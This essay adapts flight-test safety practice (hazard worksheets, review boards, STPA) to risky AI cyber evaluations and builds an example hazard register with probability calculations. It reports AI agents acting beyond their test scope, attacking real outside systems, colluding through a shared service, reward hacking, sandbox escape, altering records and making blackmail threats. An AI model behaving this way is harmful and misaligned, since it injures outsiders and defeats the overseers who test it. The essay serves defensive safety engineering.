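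The percentages predate the current standard, MIL-STD-882E. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, show the same cut-offs as examples in an earlier edition, MIL-STD-882C. According to later NDIA slides, 882E does not require numerical assessments. The test centre keeps the numbers but admits that they are hard to calculate with confidence for new and unproven systems, so it adds descriptions. Level B, for example, fits a test at the design limits, or one where similar testing has almost led to a mishap.

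The standard and the test centre use different risk ratings for similar boxes in their matrices. The 882E matrix, as NDIA reproduces it, uses High, Serious, Medium and Low. After controls, the flutter hazard is therefore rated "Medium" at the test centre and "Serious" under the standard, though it sits in the same box. Anyone comparing two registers should compare hazards by box rather than by rating.

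Three boxes differ in more than name, because the test centre has moved them down to Negligible. It justified the move by multiplying cost by probability. The highest value in its original Negligible region was $60,000 × 0.01 = $600, and the Marginal box at Level D also comes to at most $600,000 × 0.001 = $600. This calculation can't be done for the Catastrophic column, which has no upper limit on cost.

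In the invented test, controls lowered the probability of losing the jet but left the severity unchanged, because losing the aircraft is Catastrophic by definition even if the crew ejects safely. Probability Level D covers a factor of 1,000, so a control can make a mishap ten times less likely, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, without changing the rating. The test centre acknowledges this, and risk matrices have other general defects. The rating is still useful because it determines who has to sign.

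### The board and the signature

The team takes its worksheets and a proposed overall rating to a safety review board, which includes at least a technical expert and someone with experience of running similar tests. No member may have a vested interest in the test's success, and the Air Force Test Center's definition of vested interest covers reputation and professional standing as well as money. The member who chairs the board must be outside the influence of the organisation running the test and have a direct line to the commander. The other reviewers should come from outside the test unit, especially for riskier tests, but the rules don't require it.

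The board can change any rating. If it doubts that the flutter measurements will be accurate enough and moves the hazard from Level D to Level C, the rating rises from Medium to High even though the aircraft has not changed.

The overall rating can't be lower than the worst worksheet rating, but it can be higher. If the pod test had six independent hazards, each with a 0.05% chance of destroying the aircraft, each would be rated Medium. The chance that at least one of them destroys the aircraft is 1 − 0.9995⁶, or about 0.3%. That probability is Level C, so the test as a whole would be rated High. The board also has to allow for the complexity of the test and for hazards that nobody has thought of.

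A squadron commander can approve a test rated Low or Negligible, and a Medium test goes to the group commander one level up. A High test needs approval from the commander of the test centre, who may delegate the decision in writing to the commander of a test wing. The approver has to sign, and silence doesn't count as consent. The approver normally stays away from the board meeting to avoid influencing the rating. If the reviewers disagree, the chair decides and records the disagreement, and the dissenting reviewer is supposed to write to the approver directly. The board may also recommend against flying all or part of the test.

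According to the slides with the 882E matrix, the defence department has required a decision on whether to accept a risk before people or equipment are exposed to the hazard since March 2007. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) sets out eight steps. In a separate step between reducing a risk and accepting it, the team verifies that the controls work. Anthropic and its contractor missed the equivalent check of their test machines.

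### When the test departs from the plan

Before take-off, the team briefs everyone on the hazards, the controls and the conditions for going ahead. The crew then flies from approved test cards, which set out each manoeuvre step by step. The team may reorder the cards as long as it keeps the build-up intact.

The Air Force Test Center lists events that put a test on hold, including damage, crossing a safety limit, results worse than predicted, a hazard that occurs more often than expected, and a control that fails and lets a hazard occur. The team stops the affected part of the test, consults an independent safety officer and writes down what it thinks happened. Only the commander who approved the test, or someone more senior, can restart it. A similar rule would have required someone with authority to sign off before OpenAI's runs continued on the repaired software service.

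Changes to the plan also need approval. If a change alters the rating, the commander for the higher of the old and new ratings must sign, so a team can't argue a test down to Medium and then take it to a more junior officer. Teams also review each safety plan at least every three years, which would be far too long an interval for AI tests. But AISI might have caught its outdated judgement about internet access if it had required a new signature for any new hazard or any condition beyond those approved.

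### What flight testers doubt about their own method

An archive of old worksheets saves time, but it also makes a team more likely to copy last year's hazards into this year's worksheet. Oxford's *Simplifying the Test Hazard Analysis* describes how his team at Honda Research Institute, which is working on an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, tries to prevent this. The team starts the search for hazards afresh even if it ran a similar test a few weeks earlier. It consults accident reports and its own earlier worksheets only after the people who designed the system have met to brainstorm what could go wrong. The Air Force also uses both kinds of source, but it lists the archive first.

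Honda also leaves numbers out of its probability bands. A prototype may fly for only 100 hours, and Oxford doesn't see how anyone could use that to support a claim about extremely rare events. Simple statistics support his view, since even 100 hours without an accident would only rule out, with 95% confidence, accident rates above about 3% per hour. Oxford's team relies on definitions in words, professional judgement and reviewers who have no stake in the project.

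Honda's idea of severity is broader than the Air Force's. Under the Air Force definitions, losing a small drone is not Catastrophic unless the cost reaches $2.5 million, but losing one vehicle could end a start-up. Oxford's team considers outside equipment, people beyond its property and the company's reputation. AI testers need to consider the first two, since the harm in 2026 fell mostly on outsiders. Including reputation is more doubtful, because it could lead a company to rate an embarrassing but harmless event above one that hurts a stranger but draws little attention.

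Wicker, an Air Force colonel who had commanded a group with 13 flight test squadrons, complained in a talk to other flight testers that teams spend too much energy arguing over whether a mishap is probable or occasional. He said they already know the rating will be "in the yellow", meaning Medium, and adjust the probabilities to match. They have a motive to do this, because a test rated High needs approval from the top of the organisation.

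Wicker thinks most of these probabilities are no better than wild guesses. He cites the DC-10 airliner, for which engineers had estimated a one-in-a-billion chance of losing thrust together with a fault in the slats (movable surfaces at the front of the wing). He says this happened four times, including in the 1979 crash that is still the deadliest on US soil.

Testers also can't use a worksheet to control a hazard that nobody has listed. After a Gulfstream business jet crashed on a test flight, US investigators found that one contributing factor was a failure to make sure the hazards had been fully identified. Wicker sorted 18 flight-test accidents from a seven-and-a-half-year period into random failures, errors in operations or compliance, and uncertainty about the aircraft. He suspects that uncertainty causes most flight-test accidents, but he calls this a conjecture and wants a student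 to check it against more records. His sample is small and includes only accidents whose reports he could get.

### Risk awareness

After Wicker lost two aircraft and one person in two years of command, he and his squadrons developed an approach they call risk awareness. He defines it as the perception of uncertainty and its possible consequences. The idea comes from situational awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft. A pilot who starts missing radio calls knows that their situational awareness is low, and a test team that keeps being surprised should likewise conclude that its risk awareness is low.

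The argument depends on a distinction between chance and ignorance. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but can calculate the odds. Risk matrices suit problems like this. In flight testing, the team often doesn't know the odds, and sometimes doesn't know all the possible outcomes. Part of that ignorance is reducible, meaning wind-tunnel work, simulation or another build-up flight would remove it.

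A board that works this way spends less time choosing between Level C and Level D. It asks what the team doesn't know, which tests the team skipped for lack of time or money, how confident the team is in what it claims to know, and whether the schedule leaves time to learn. The last question matters because deadlines and budgets push a programme towards an accident, and nobody knows how close it is.

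In one of Wicker's examples, an experienced A-10 pilot wanted to try a new manoeuvre for reacting to a threat. A young captain asked whether anyone had analysed the dive. The pilot thought it unnecessary, but the squadron commanders agreed to wait for the calculation. It showed a negative time safety margin, meaning the pilot would have too little time to recover before reaching the ground. The pilot might still have noticed and pulled out. The example supports the method, but Wicker developed it himself and heard about this success afterwards. He does not compare accident rates with and without it.

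Another squadron applies the same idea in its control room, where engineers can feed the pilot's inputs into a simulation during the flight and compare its response with the real aircraft's. If the two differ, the engineers can see where their understanding of the aircraft is wrong before anything breaks.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from Nancy Leveson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a more systematic way to find hazards missing from the register. Older methods usually focus on which part might break, but an accident can also happen when every part works as designed, especially if software and people are involved. Analysts using STPA therefore look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause harm in a particular situation.

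The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, showing the commands sent to each part and the feedback that comes back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give or withhold it, and what would happen if it came too early or too late, or lasted too long or not long enough. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about. Often the controller, whether a pilot or a program, is acting on wrong assumptions about the situation.

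Wicker was reluctant to accept STPA until he applied it to the break-up of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane whose tail section, which pilots called the feather, could swing upwards to slow its descent. Locks held the feather in place. On the fourth powered flight, the co-pilot was due to release them at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he did so before the craft had gone supersonic. The air forces overpowered the mechanism holding the feather down, and the craft broke apart within about four seconds.

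An analyst who asked what would happen if the command "unlock the feather" came too early would have identified this accident in advance. The designers had guarded against unlocking too late. If the feather was still locked at 1.5 times the speed of sound, a warning light came on, and if it was still locked at 1.8, the crew had to abort the burn. The pilots' handbook had no caution against unlocking early, and on previous flights crews had unlocked at 1.2 and 1.3. One of the engineers told investigators that the team hadn't thought such an error possible. Wicker concedes that hindsight makes the answer look easier to find than it was.

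He also has two reservations about STPA. One is that engineers may respond to each unsafe command by adding more automation. In 2009, when an Air France airliner stalled over the Atlantic, the co-pilot kept the nose up until the plane hit the water. Adding a system that automatically pushes the nose down in a stall could cause a crash when a plane is close to the ground. Each added part also multiplies the number of states the system can be in.

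His other reservation is that STPA depends on a model of how the system behaves, which testers are still building. Wicker and Leveson have debated this several times and agreed to disagree. Wicker seems right that the method can't supply facts that nobody has. But in the SpaceShipTwo case, the designers knew about the air loads and hadn't asked the question that would have revealed the hazard. STPA is therefore probably most useful for hazards that a team could work out from what it already knows.

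### O'Connor's case for using these methods on AI

*The Right Stuff for AI* argues that AI developers should learn from flight testing. O'Connor, a US Space Force major who had tested remotely piloted aircraft at the Air Force Test Center, wrote the article in late 2023 while a fellow at CSET. He draws three lessons from aviation: standards should cover the human operator as well as the machine, tests should use realistic tasks instead of ideal conditions, and testers should expand the safe envelope step by step.

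An aircraft's envelope is the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. If it flies too fast, its structure may fail, and if it flies too slowly, it stalls. Testers begin in the middle of the envelope, where they trust the design most, so a first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. They then work outwards, and their results are used to set the limits for ordinary pilots. O'Connor wants AI developers to set similar limits on where people use a system and what it may do, with software to enforce the limits or at least alert the operator.

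O'Connor notes that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's and may move if the system keeps learning. The same input can also produce different outputs. He leaves open whether AI is inherently harder to analyse or merely lacks good instruments and decades of experience. He takes some encouragement from medicine, where researchers have learned a great deal about the human body despite its complexity.

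The case for realistic tasks and shared lessons is convincing. But O'Connor is mainly concerned with making AI systems safe to use, and stepwise expansion is harder to apply to the risk of the test itself. In a flutter test, the obvious next step is to fly 10 knots faster, and damping at one speed helps predict damping at the next. An AI team could also start small, with one agent, a short run and no internet connection. But nobody has shown that a model's behaviour in a one-hour run predicts what it will do in a week, or that a lone agent's behaviour predicts what hundreds will do when they can exchange messages. Stepwise expansion would still limit the damage at each step, but it would give less warning about the next one.

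### What makes the practice work for aircraft

The worksheets, the independent board and the signature would make sense for almost any dangerous test, but the ratings and the build-up depend on facts about aircraft that AI testers can't assume also hold for models.

Engineers largely understand the physics of aircraft, so they can predict the flutter speed before the pod test. If the predicted margin is large enough, the Air Force doesn't have to treat that part of the test as elevated risk. Two of the events that put a test on hold, worse results than predicted and a hazard that occurs more often than expected, can only be identified if someone has made a prediction. Unlike OpenAI's agents, an aircraft also doesn't search for a way around the test limits, so a control that works on a passive machine may fail against a program that tries one route after another.

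The aircraft and its surroundings limit the damage a test flight can do. A jet carries a known amount of fuel, flies for a few hours and can only fall within a certain distance, so the team can work out a danger area and choose an empty range. The open-ended Catastrophic band therefore causes few problems in practice. The package that Anthropic's model published in a public software repository had no danger area, because anyone in the world could have installed it.

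Test pilots know they are in a test, hear the hazards at the briefing, train for the emergency response and can end the flight themselves. People on the ground haven't agreed to any of this, and testers protect them by keeping the aircraft away from them. Nearly all the people affected by the AI incidents of 2026 were like the people on the ground, but nobody had made sure they were out of the test's reach.

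Flight testers can also draw on records of past accidents. The Air Force Test Center keeps searchable archives of safety plans and lessons learned, and it uses past events to define its probability levels. A test belongs in Level A, the highest, if a mishap has occurred during similar testing. AI testing has only a short public record, most of it from 2026, but that is enough to apply this definition. A team that repeated one of the July set-ups unchanged would have to start at a mishap probability of more than 10%.

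## Finding the hazards of an AI test and writing the register

The Air Force starts its search for hazards in an archive of old worksheets. A team testing AI models has almost no such archive, so a good starting point is a list of what the test creates, such as a model without its filters or a folder of new attack code. As in flight testing, the team can leave out hazards that would exist without the test.

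In an invented example, a developer hires a contractor to test how well a new model attacks computer networks. The contractor has built 40 challenges, each a simulated company network with a hidden file to steal. The model attempts each challenge 50 times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Each run may last a day, and 100 run at once, so the test takes up to 20 days. The developer has switched off the filters that normally block requests for cyberattacks, which makes this a reduced-safeguard model. The model works as an agent in a sandbox that both companies believe has no internet access.

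### An inventory and three questions

The inventory for this test includes the model, the attack tools in the sandbox, the prompts, everything the runs leave behind, and the keys, which are secret codes that programs send with their requests to the model. An inventory can also include people, such as the participants in a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, because they leave with new skills.

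For each item, the team asks who could be harmed, by what route, and what the team assumes will prevent it. Someone who steals a key, for example, could use the model to help attack anyone. The thief might find the key on a laptop or in a log file. The team assumes that only the test software ever holds the key, and it writes that assumption down so that people can check it.

That assumption failed at METR in March 2026. A researcher had left a key on a publicly reachable server, and a flaw had disabled the server's login check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, an attacker used the key for three weeks, longer than the invented test would last. METR struggled to distinguish the theft from its own work because its researchers routinely send models huge numbers of requests. The key gave access only to models that were already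 public, and METR (2026) counts the theft as a near-miss. In the invented test, the same mistake would give a stranger access to a model with its cyber filters off.

Engineers have formal techniques for this kind of questioning. In the Structured What-If Technique, for example, a group asks "what if?" about each of a set of prompts, such as timing and amounts. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, review several such techniques and think they are hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because engineers developed them for bounded systems that behave predictably. They also find that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and give less systematic attention to affordances, meaning the tools and access that people give the model. An inventory helps correct this because many of its entries are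 affordances. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, similarly search for hazards by going through a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances.

### The kinds of harm to look for

An agent may act outside the test's scope or escape from the sandbox. AISI's agents went outside the scope without escaping, because they used a connection that AISI had given them. In the invented test, an agent could do the same by attacking another run's target inside the sandbox.

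Outsiders may also steal the model or get access to it. To steal it, they would have to copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, which in this test stay on the developer's servers. Getting access is easier than stealing the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group were using the model the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A team planning a test should therefore count the people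 at the contractor who can reach the model, not just the companies it has approved.

Uplift can come from a test's outputs, such as attack code that also works on real software, or from its methods, such as a prompt that gets unusually good results from a model. METR ran a public website for reading transcripts, and somebody had accidentally loaded sensitive model data into the database behind it. An independent researcher found a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data and reported it to METR. Attackers had already probed the site, apparently without finding the bug.

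A test can also harm its participants and testers. The deceived TaskRabbit worker, for example, was harmed slightly. Only staff take part in the invented test, but a reviewer who opens a file written by an agent may run attack code on an office laptop.

If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the break-in may be illegal, and so may keeping any personal data it brings back. The contract between the two companies is no defence, because the contractor can consent only to attacks on its own machines. If it rents its servers, it may need the hosting company's permission even for those. Before the test, the team should ask a lawyer which events it would have to report and to whom.

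Test material can also contaminate later training. If transcripts end up in the training data, the next model may already know the answers to the test, and it may pick up the behaviour they show. In some of Anthropic's earlier tests, its models threatened people with blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If that explanation is right, developers have good reason to keep 2,000 transcripts of a model attacking companies out of its successor's training data.

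Finally, a test can give false reassurance. Suppose the model solves 16 of the 40 challenges, or 40%, and the developer requires stronger safeguards for scores of 45% or more. If 8 of the challenges were impossible, the model solved 16 of the 32 possible ones, or 50%, and the developer will release it with safeguards that are too weak.

These eight kinds of harm are meant to prompt discussion, and a team can go through all of them and still miss a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that such lists may give a misleading sense of completeness. They note that databases of past incidents have a similar weakness, because many rely on voluntary reports and may favour the events that attracted the most attention.

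### Convergence Analysis's six risks

In *Improving the safety of AI evals*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) drew up an early list of this kind for Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group. They thought people were neglecting the risks of evaluations, and that careless evaluations might make AI less safe. The table sorts their six risks into harms from running a test and harms from relying on its result.

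| Risk | Source of the harm | Evidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns to deceive by trying to pass tests. | Running | Partial, and from training |
| Tests reject models that are openly bad and pass those that hide it. | Relying | Indirect |
| Tests give developers, or the model itself, a target for improving dangerous abilities. | Running | None from the 2026 incidents |
| A passed test makes people overconfident and reckless. | Relying | One clear small case |
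| Models learn from tests, so early use leaves fewer good ones for later. | Relying | Indirect |
| Testers build a dangerous model to try out their defences, and it gets away. | Running | Strong, but for ordinary models |

The events of 2026 give the most support to the last risk. Mckernon and Shovelain argued that a company can trust the people it hires to test airport security, but can't assume that an AI model playing the attacker is acting in good faith. They added that new prompts, tools and software can turn a familiar model into something new without the testers noticing. This fits OpenAI's preliminary finding that its models misbehaved far less with the software and instructions used in its products.

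Their advice to learn everything possible from cooperative models before trying hostile ones fits Anthropic's July incidents less well. Anthropic states that the models in those incidents had kept their safety training and lacked only the filters and monitoring that come with the released products. Anthropic had not set out to make any of them hostile, so a team could have followed the advice and still had the same incidents.

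Mckernon and Shovelain compare the risk that models learn deception to bacteria evolving resistance as they spread through stronger and stronger doses of an antibiotic. The analogy holds only if something carries over from one test to the next. Running a test doesn't change a model's weights, so the model learns nothing lasting unless the developer later trains on the results.

Training a model on tasks that allow cheating can lead it to misbehave in other ways. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public models, misbehaved less. Cheating in training is not the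 same as deceiving an evaluator, and another AI model simulated the systems under attack. The result still matters for test design because a developer can easily reuse a test challenge as a training task, and a faulty challenge would then reward the wrong behaviour.

There is less evidence about deceptive models passing tests. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic describes agents altering records and mislabelling a transcript. A model that does this could plausibly pass a test it should fail. However, the 2026 incidents were discovered because models misbehaved during tests, so they can't show how often a model behaves well in a test and badly afterwards.

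Anthropic showed a small degree of overconfidence in July, when it was encouraged by its research model's restraint, which rarely appeared in later replays. Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks, but a developer in a hurry might have released the model by then.

The claim that tests become less reliable with use has indirect support, because the misbehaving models in Anthropic's later simulations had often identified the situation as fake. It isn't clear whether they learned to do this from earlier tests.

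### Five rows of the register

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register record the scope and assumptions behind each risk, how the team found it, and how the entries change over time. Wisakanto and colleagues say that one failed assumption can invalidate an entire safety assessment, and that current assessments often leave their assumptions undocumented. The table below therefore adds two columns to the flight-test worksheet, one for the assumption and one for the check. In a real register, the team would also name a person as the owner and rate each row.

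| Hazard and causes | Possible harm | Controls | Assumption relied on | How the team checks it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test machines can reach real systems, because of an open network setting or a flaw in a shared service. | Agents break into strangers' systems. | A firewall blocks all other traffic. The prompt lists the permitted targets and forbids all others. | The only route out of the sandbox leads to the model. | Before each batch, engineers from both companies separately try to reach outside addresses from every machine. One success cancels the batch. | Contractor's network engineer |
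| 2. An agent has orders to attack but no working target, because the challenge is impossible or the target has crashed. | The agent attacks other machines. | The contractor removes broken challenges. Agents may give up without penalty. | Every challenge has a solution, and the command for giving up works. | A person solves each challenge on the final set-up and tries the command. | Contractor's challenge designer |
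| 3. Anyone who holds the key can use the reduced-safeguard model, and staff may copy the key to a laptop or a log. | Outsiders use the model for real attacks. | The contractor keeps the key outside the sandbox. The key expires after 20 days. | Every request made with the key comes from a test run. | Each day the owner compares the developer's count of requests with the contractor's run records. | Developer's access manager |
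| 4. Transcripts contain attack code that works on real software, because the challenges copy real products. | A reader attacks people who use the software. | The contractor keeps the transcripts in one restricted folder. | Only the six people on the access list can open the folder. | Each week a colleague who is not on the list tries to open it, and the owner reads the access log. | Contractor's records manager |
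| 5. The score treats broken challenges and refusals as signs of low ability. | The developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. | The team leaves invalid runs out of the score and reports how many there were. | A failed run means the model could not do the task. | Somebody outside the test team reads 150 failed runs, including some from every challenge. | Developer's evaluation lead |

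The first row describes the sandbox with the words "the only route out leads to the model". The sandbox needs that route because the agents work on the contractor's servers and the model runs on the developer's. "No internet access" would not be quite accurate, and an engineer would have to guess which connections are acceptable. With the wording in the row, the engineer can test every other route.

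Several of these checks follow what Anthropic now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The organisations must verify the network isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. Anthropic also wants the prompt to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false. Before the runs begin, the model should try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing this at length because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs.

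The check on the key works because the test has a fixed size. The contractor knows which runs took place each day and how many requests each one made, so if its records are good, it can spot a thief's requests within a day. METR's researchers were doing open-ended work, so no particular amount of use would have looked suspicious.

The number in the fifth row comes from this calculation. If the model quietly refused in 2% of the failed runs, a reviewer who read 40 of them at random would have a 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%, chance of seeing at least one refusal. With 150 runs, the chance is about 95%. Random reading is a poor way to find a broken challenge, though, because all 50 of its runs fail and the sample may contain none of them, so the reviewer also has to include some runs from every challenge.

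### A hazard that the inventory missed

The inventory led the team to look at individual items, such as a network, a key and a folder. In STPA, analysts work out when each command in a system would be dangerous, so they look at how those items interact.

In the invented test, the developer's evaluation lead controls the contractor, the contractor's operator controls the runs, and a scheduling program starts the agents and deletes their targets. Alerts go to the operator, and the developer gets a summary every morning. One command is "stop all runs", and an analyst using STPA asks what would happen if it came too late.

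Late one night, the operator gets an alert that an agent has contacted an unfamiliar machine. Attacks are normal in this test, so she isn't sure the alert matters. She pauses that run, but under the contract only the developer may stop the whole test. She writes to the evaluation lead, who answers seven hours later. If about 100 agents keep working and each acts every 20 seconds, they take around 126,000 actions in that time.

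The monitor worked, the operator followed the rules, and the stop command would have worked. A team that checked each part separately could have approved them all.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes an unsafe command in five parts. Here they would be the controller (the operator), the command (stop all runs), the problem with it (it comes too late), the situation (an agent is attacking a real system) and the resulting hazard (the other agents keep running). Writing out all five makes it harder to settle for a vague entry such as "slow response".

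Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found a similar hazard when they applied STPA to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company. Safety staff shut down the agent only after it had done harm. In one scenario, they saw the problem but the decision procedure took too long, and in another the warning reached them late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that badly timed commands may be especially hard to deal with when an AI system acts much faster than its human controllers.

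The team can now add a sixth row for the hazard that the person who sees the alert can't stop the test. The control is to give the operator the power to stop it. This assumes that whoever is on duty can stop all runs within five minutes, at any hour. In that time, 100 agents would take about 1,500 actions. The contractor's operations manager owns the row and checks the assumption with an unannounced drill at night.

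Asking the same question about timing reveals a gap in row 2. If the scheduling program deletes each target 24 hours after creating it, a run that starts late may continue for hours with nothing legitimate to attack. The person who solved the challenge on the first morning would not have noticed this. Anthropic's research model lost its target in this way.

Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts applying STPA to the same material would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They worked from public documents, whereas a contractor can watch its own night shift. They also didn't rank their hazards or confirm that any of them occurs in practice.

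### How a register fails

Many rows are too vague to check. A typical row might list the hazard as "sandbox escape", the control as "strong isolation and monitoring", and the owner as "security". That control isn't specific enough to fail any check, and the owner is a department, whose members may each expect somebody else to do the work. Reviewers can ask whether an engineer from outside the team could perform the row's check tomorrow and get a result that would stop the test. Comparing the network settings with the design document isn't enough, because it only catches differences between the two. The check would still pass if both companies had misunderstood the design, as Anthropic and its contractor did.

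Published plans often don't name an owner for a safety measure. Carlucci and colleagues looked for the person or team responsible for each safety measure that AI developers describe in public. They found nobody named for reporting incidents, assessing catastrophic risk, maintaining the access policy, or pausing or restricting a system. They did find a named authority that could widen a model's use. The companies may well have people in the missing roles and not have disclosed them, but a contractor still wouldn't know whom to call.

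A clear row can also fail if people explain away the result. Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, and that in some cases human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Reviewers are probably more tempted to dismiss warnings in a cyber test, where a model that attacks something appears to be doing its assigned task. The first row of the register therefore includes a rule, set in advance, that one successful connection cancels the batch.

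Assumptions shared by several rows are harder to see. The network assumption appears only in the first of the five rows, but three others also depend on it. An agent without a working target can't do much damage if it can't reach real systems. A key that gets into a log inside the sandbox is safer if the log can't leave the sandbox. The restricted folder protects the attack code only if the agents haven't already posted it somewhere else. One open connection would therefore weaken all four rows in every run.

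Suppose each of the four controls has a 1 in 20 chance of failing during the test. A reviewer who treats them as independent will put the chance that all four fail at 1 in 160,000. But if one wrong network setting would account for every failure, the chance is 1 in 20. To find such links, the team can list what must be true for each row's controls to work, then sort the register by these assumptions instead of by hazard. The assumption that the most rows depend on deserves the most careful check.

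People and organisations can also be a common cause. According to The Next Web, all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations that the same contractor built. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version, in which a company under pressure to work faster relaxes several controls over the same few months. Managers grant exceptions and engineers switch off alerts that have never caught anything. Each change seems reasonable, but they all reduce safety.

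The test may also change while the register stays the same. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version after 1,000 runs, every row will still look correct, but the team will have chosen the controls for the old model. Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of swap as a hazard, and AISI's outdated judgement about internet access was a real example. A new model should therefore require a new version of the register, even if nothing else has changed.

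No procedure can produce a row for a hazard that nobody has imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish the gaps a team knows about from risks hidden by blind spots in its method and from risks that are entirely new. The line between the last two is often unclear. Before July 2026, few people would have written a row about isolated agents organising a joint attack through a software service. But OpenAI had already repaired that service once after agents compromised it, so somebody at the company knew that this could happen. Including the people who maintain shared services in the hazard search may be the easiest way to find such hazards.

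The register can also include a row for hazards it doesn't list. The controls for this row must be general, such as a limit on how many runs go on at once and monitoring for any unusual traffic. Monitoring like this caught AISI's agents. The row also needs a check, so the team can plant a harmless oddity that no other row describes, such as a file with a strange name that appears in 20 runs on the same night. The row's owner, who should come from outside the test team, then records how long it takes somebody to ask about it.

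## Rating likelihood and severity

The rows of the register still need ratings. Row 1, in which the test machines can reach real systems, is a good place to start because past tests provide some numbers for it.

The team first has to define the event it is rating, such as an agent acting outside the test's scope against a real person or system. A looser definition that counted any cheating could make the event almost certain. AISI's *Blog* summarises a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, but an agent can cheat on a task without affecting anyone outside the test.

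### From one run to 2,000

Let p be the probability that a single run contains at least one such event. If every run has the same p and the runs are independent, one run stays clean with probability 1 − p, and all n runs stay clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event in n runs is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

While n × p is small, the chance of at least one event is close to n × p, so doubling the number of runs about doubles the risk. Once n × p is well above 1, at least one event is nearly certain, and extra runs mainly increase the number of events.

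Two published counts could supply p. The three incidents in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July would make p about 0.002%, and the chance over a 2,000-run test about 4%. But p is a rate per run, and those incidents involved six runs, so p should be 0.0043% and the chance over the whole test about 8%. The seventh run doesn't belong in this fraction because the July review missed it.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%. At 8% per run, at least one such event becomes more likely than not by the ninth run. Over 2,000 runs, at least one is nearly certain, even at 4.5% per run.

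Dividing AISI's 19 actions by the 122 runs would roughly double the rate at which runs went wrong, because some runs included several actions. A tally on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) attributes seven of the actions to a single run of Mythos 5.

### Why the rates differ, and which to use

AISI's rate per run is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, or nearly 4,000 times if one uses the uncorrected count. Most of the gap probably comes from the runs in which nothing could have happened. AISI gave all its agents an open internet connection, while Anthropic says that most of its cyber evaluations have none. Anthropic's rate therefore combines two probabilities:

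p = (chance that a run has a route to real systems) × (chance that the agent misuses the route)

If Anthropic's agents had misused open connections as often as AISI's did, the six affected runs would have come from only about 73 connected runs (6 ÷ 0.082). Anthropic's July account doesn't give the number of connected runs, so this estimate only illustrates how much including unconnected runs can lower the rate.

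The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI included failed attempts, so AISI's rate would be lower under Anthropic's stricter definition. The instructions given to the models also differed. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

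Even within AISI's test, the rate varied between models, and the overall figure of 8% doesn't match any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run out of 35, or about 3%, which leaves nine out of 43 for Mythos 5, or about 21%. The other five models had none in 44. If AISI had given Mythos 5 twice as many runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher without any change in how the models behaved.

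A team should estimate the rate of an event from past runs that resemble its own in the factors that affect that event, especially the model, but also the connection, instructions, safeguards and run length. Each extra factor it matches leaves fewer runs to count. Someone planning to test Mythos 5 with open internet access should use its 43 runs and accept a wide interval, from about 11% to 35%, because a more precise figure for seven different models would not measure the rate for Mythos 5.

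No published set of runs matches the hypothetical test, which uses a new model in a sandbox that should be closed. The team can still estimate separately how likely the sandbox is to have an open route and how likely the agent is to misuse one. AISI's runs give some idea of how often agents misuse an open route, but not of how often a supposedly closed sandbox is open, because AISI opened its connection on purpose.

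### One fault, 2,000 runs

All 2,000 runs in the invented test use the same network, so a wrong setting that leaves a route open for one run leaves it open for all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of such a fault and that nobody would notice it during the test.

The runs share one fault, so the fault's 5% chance applies once to the whole test. If the route is open, an event is nearly certain, and if it is closed, this hazard can't cause one. The chance of at least one event is therefore about 5%. Multiplying 5% by AISI's 8.2% to get 0.41% a run, then putting that into the formula, would give 99.97%, because it wrongly applies the fault's 5% chance to each run separately.

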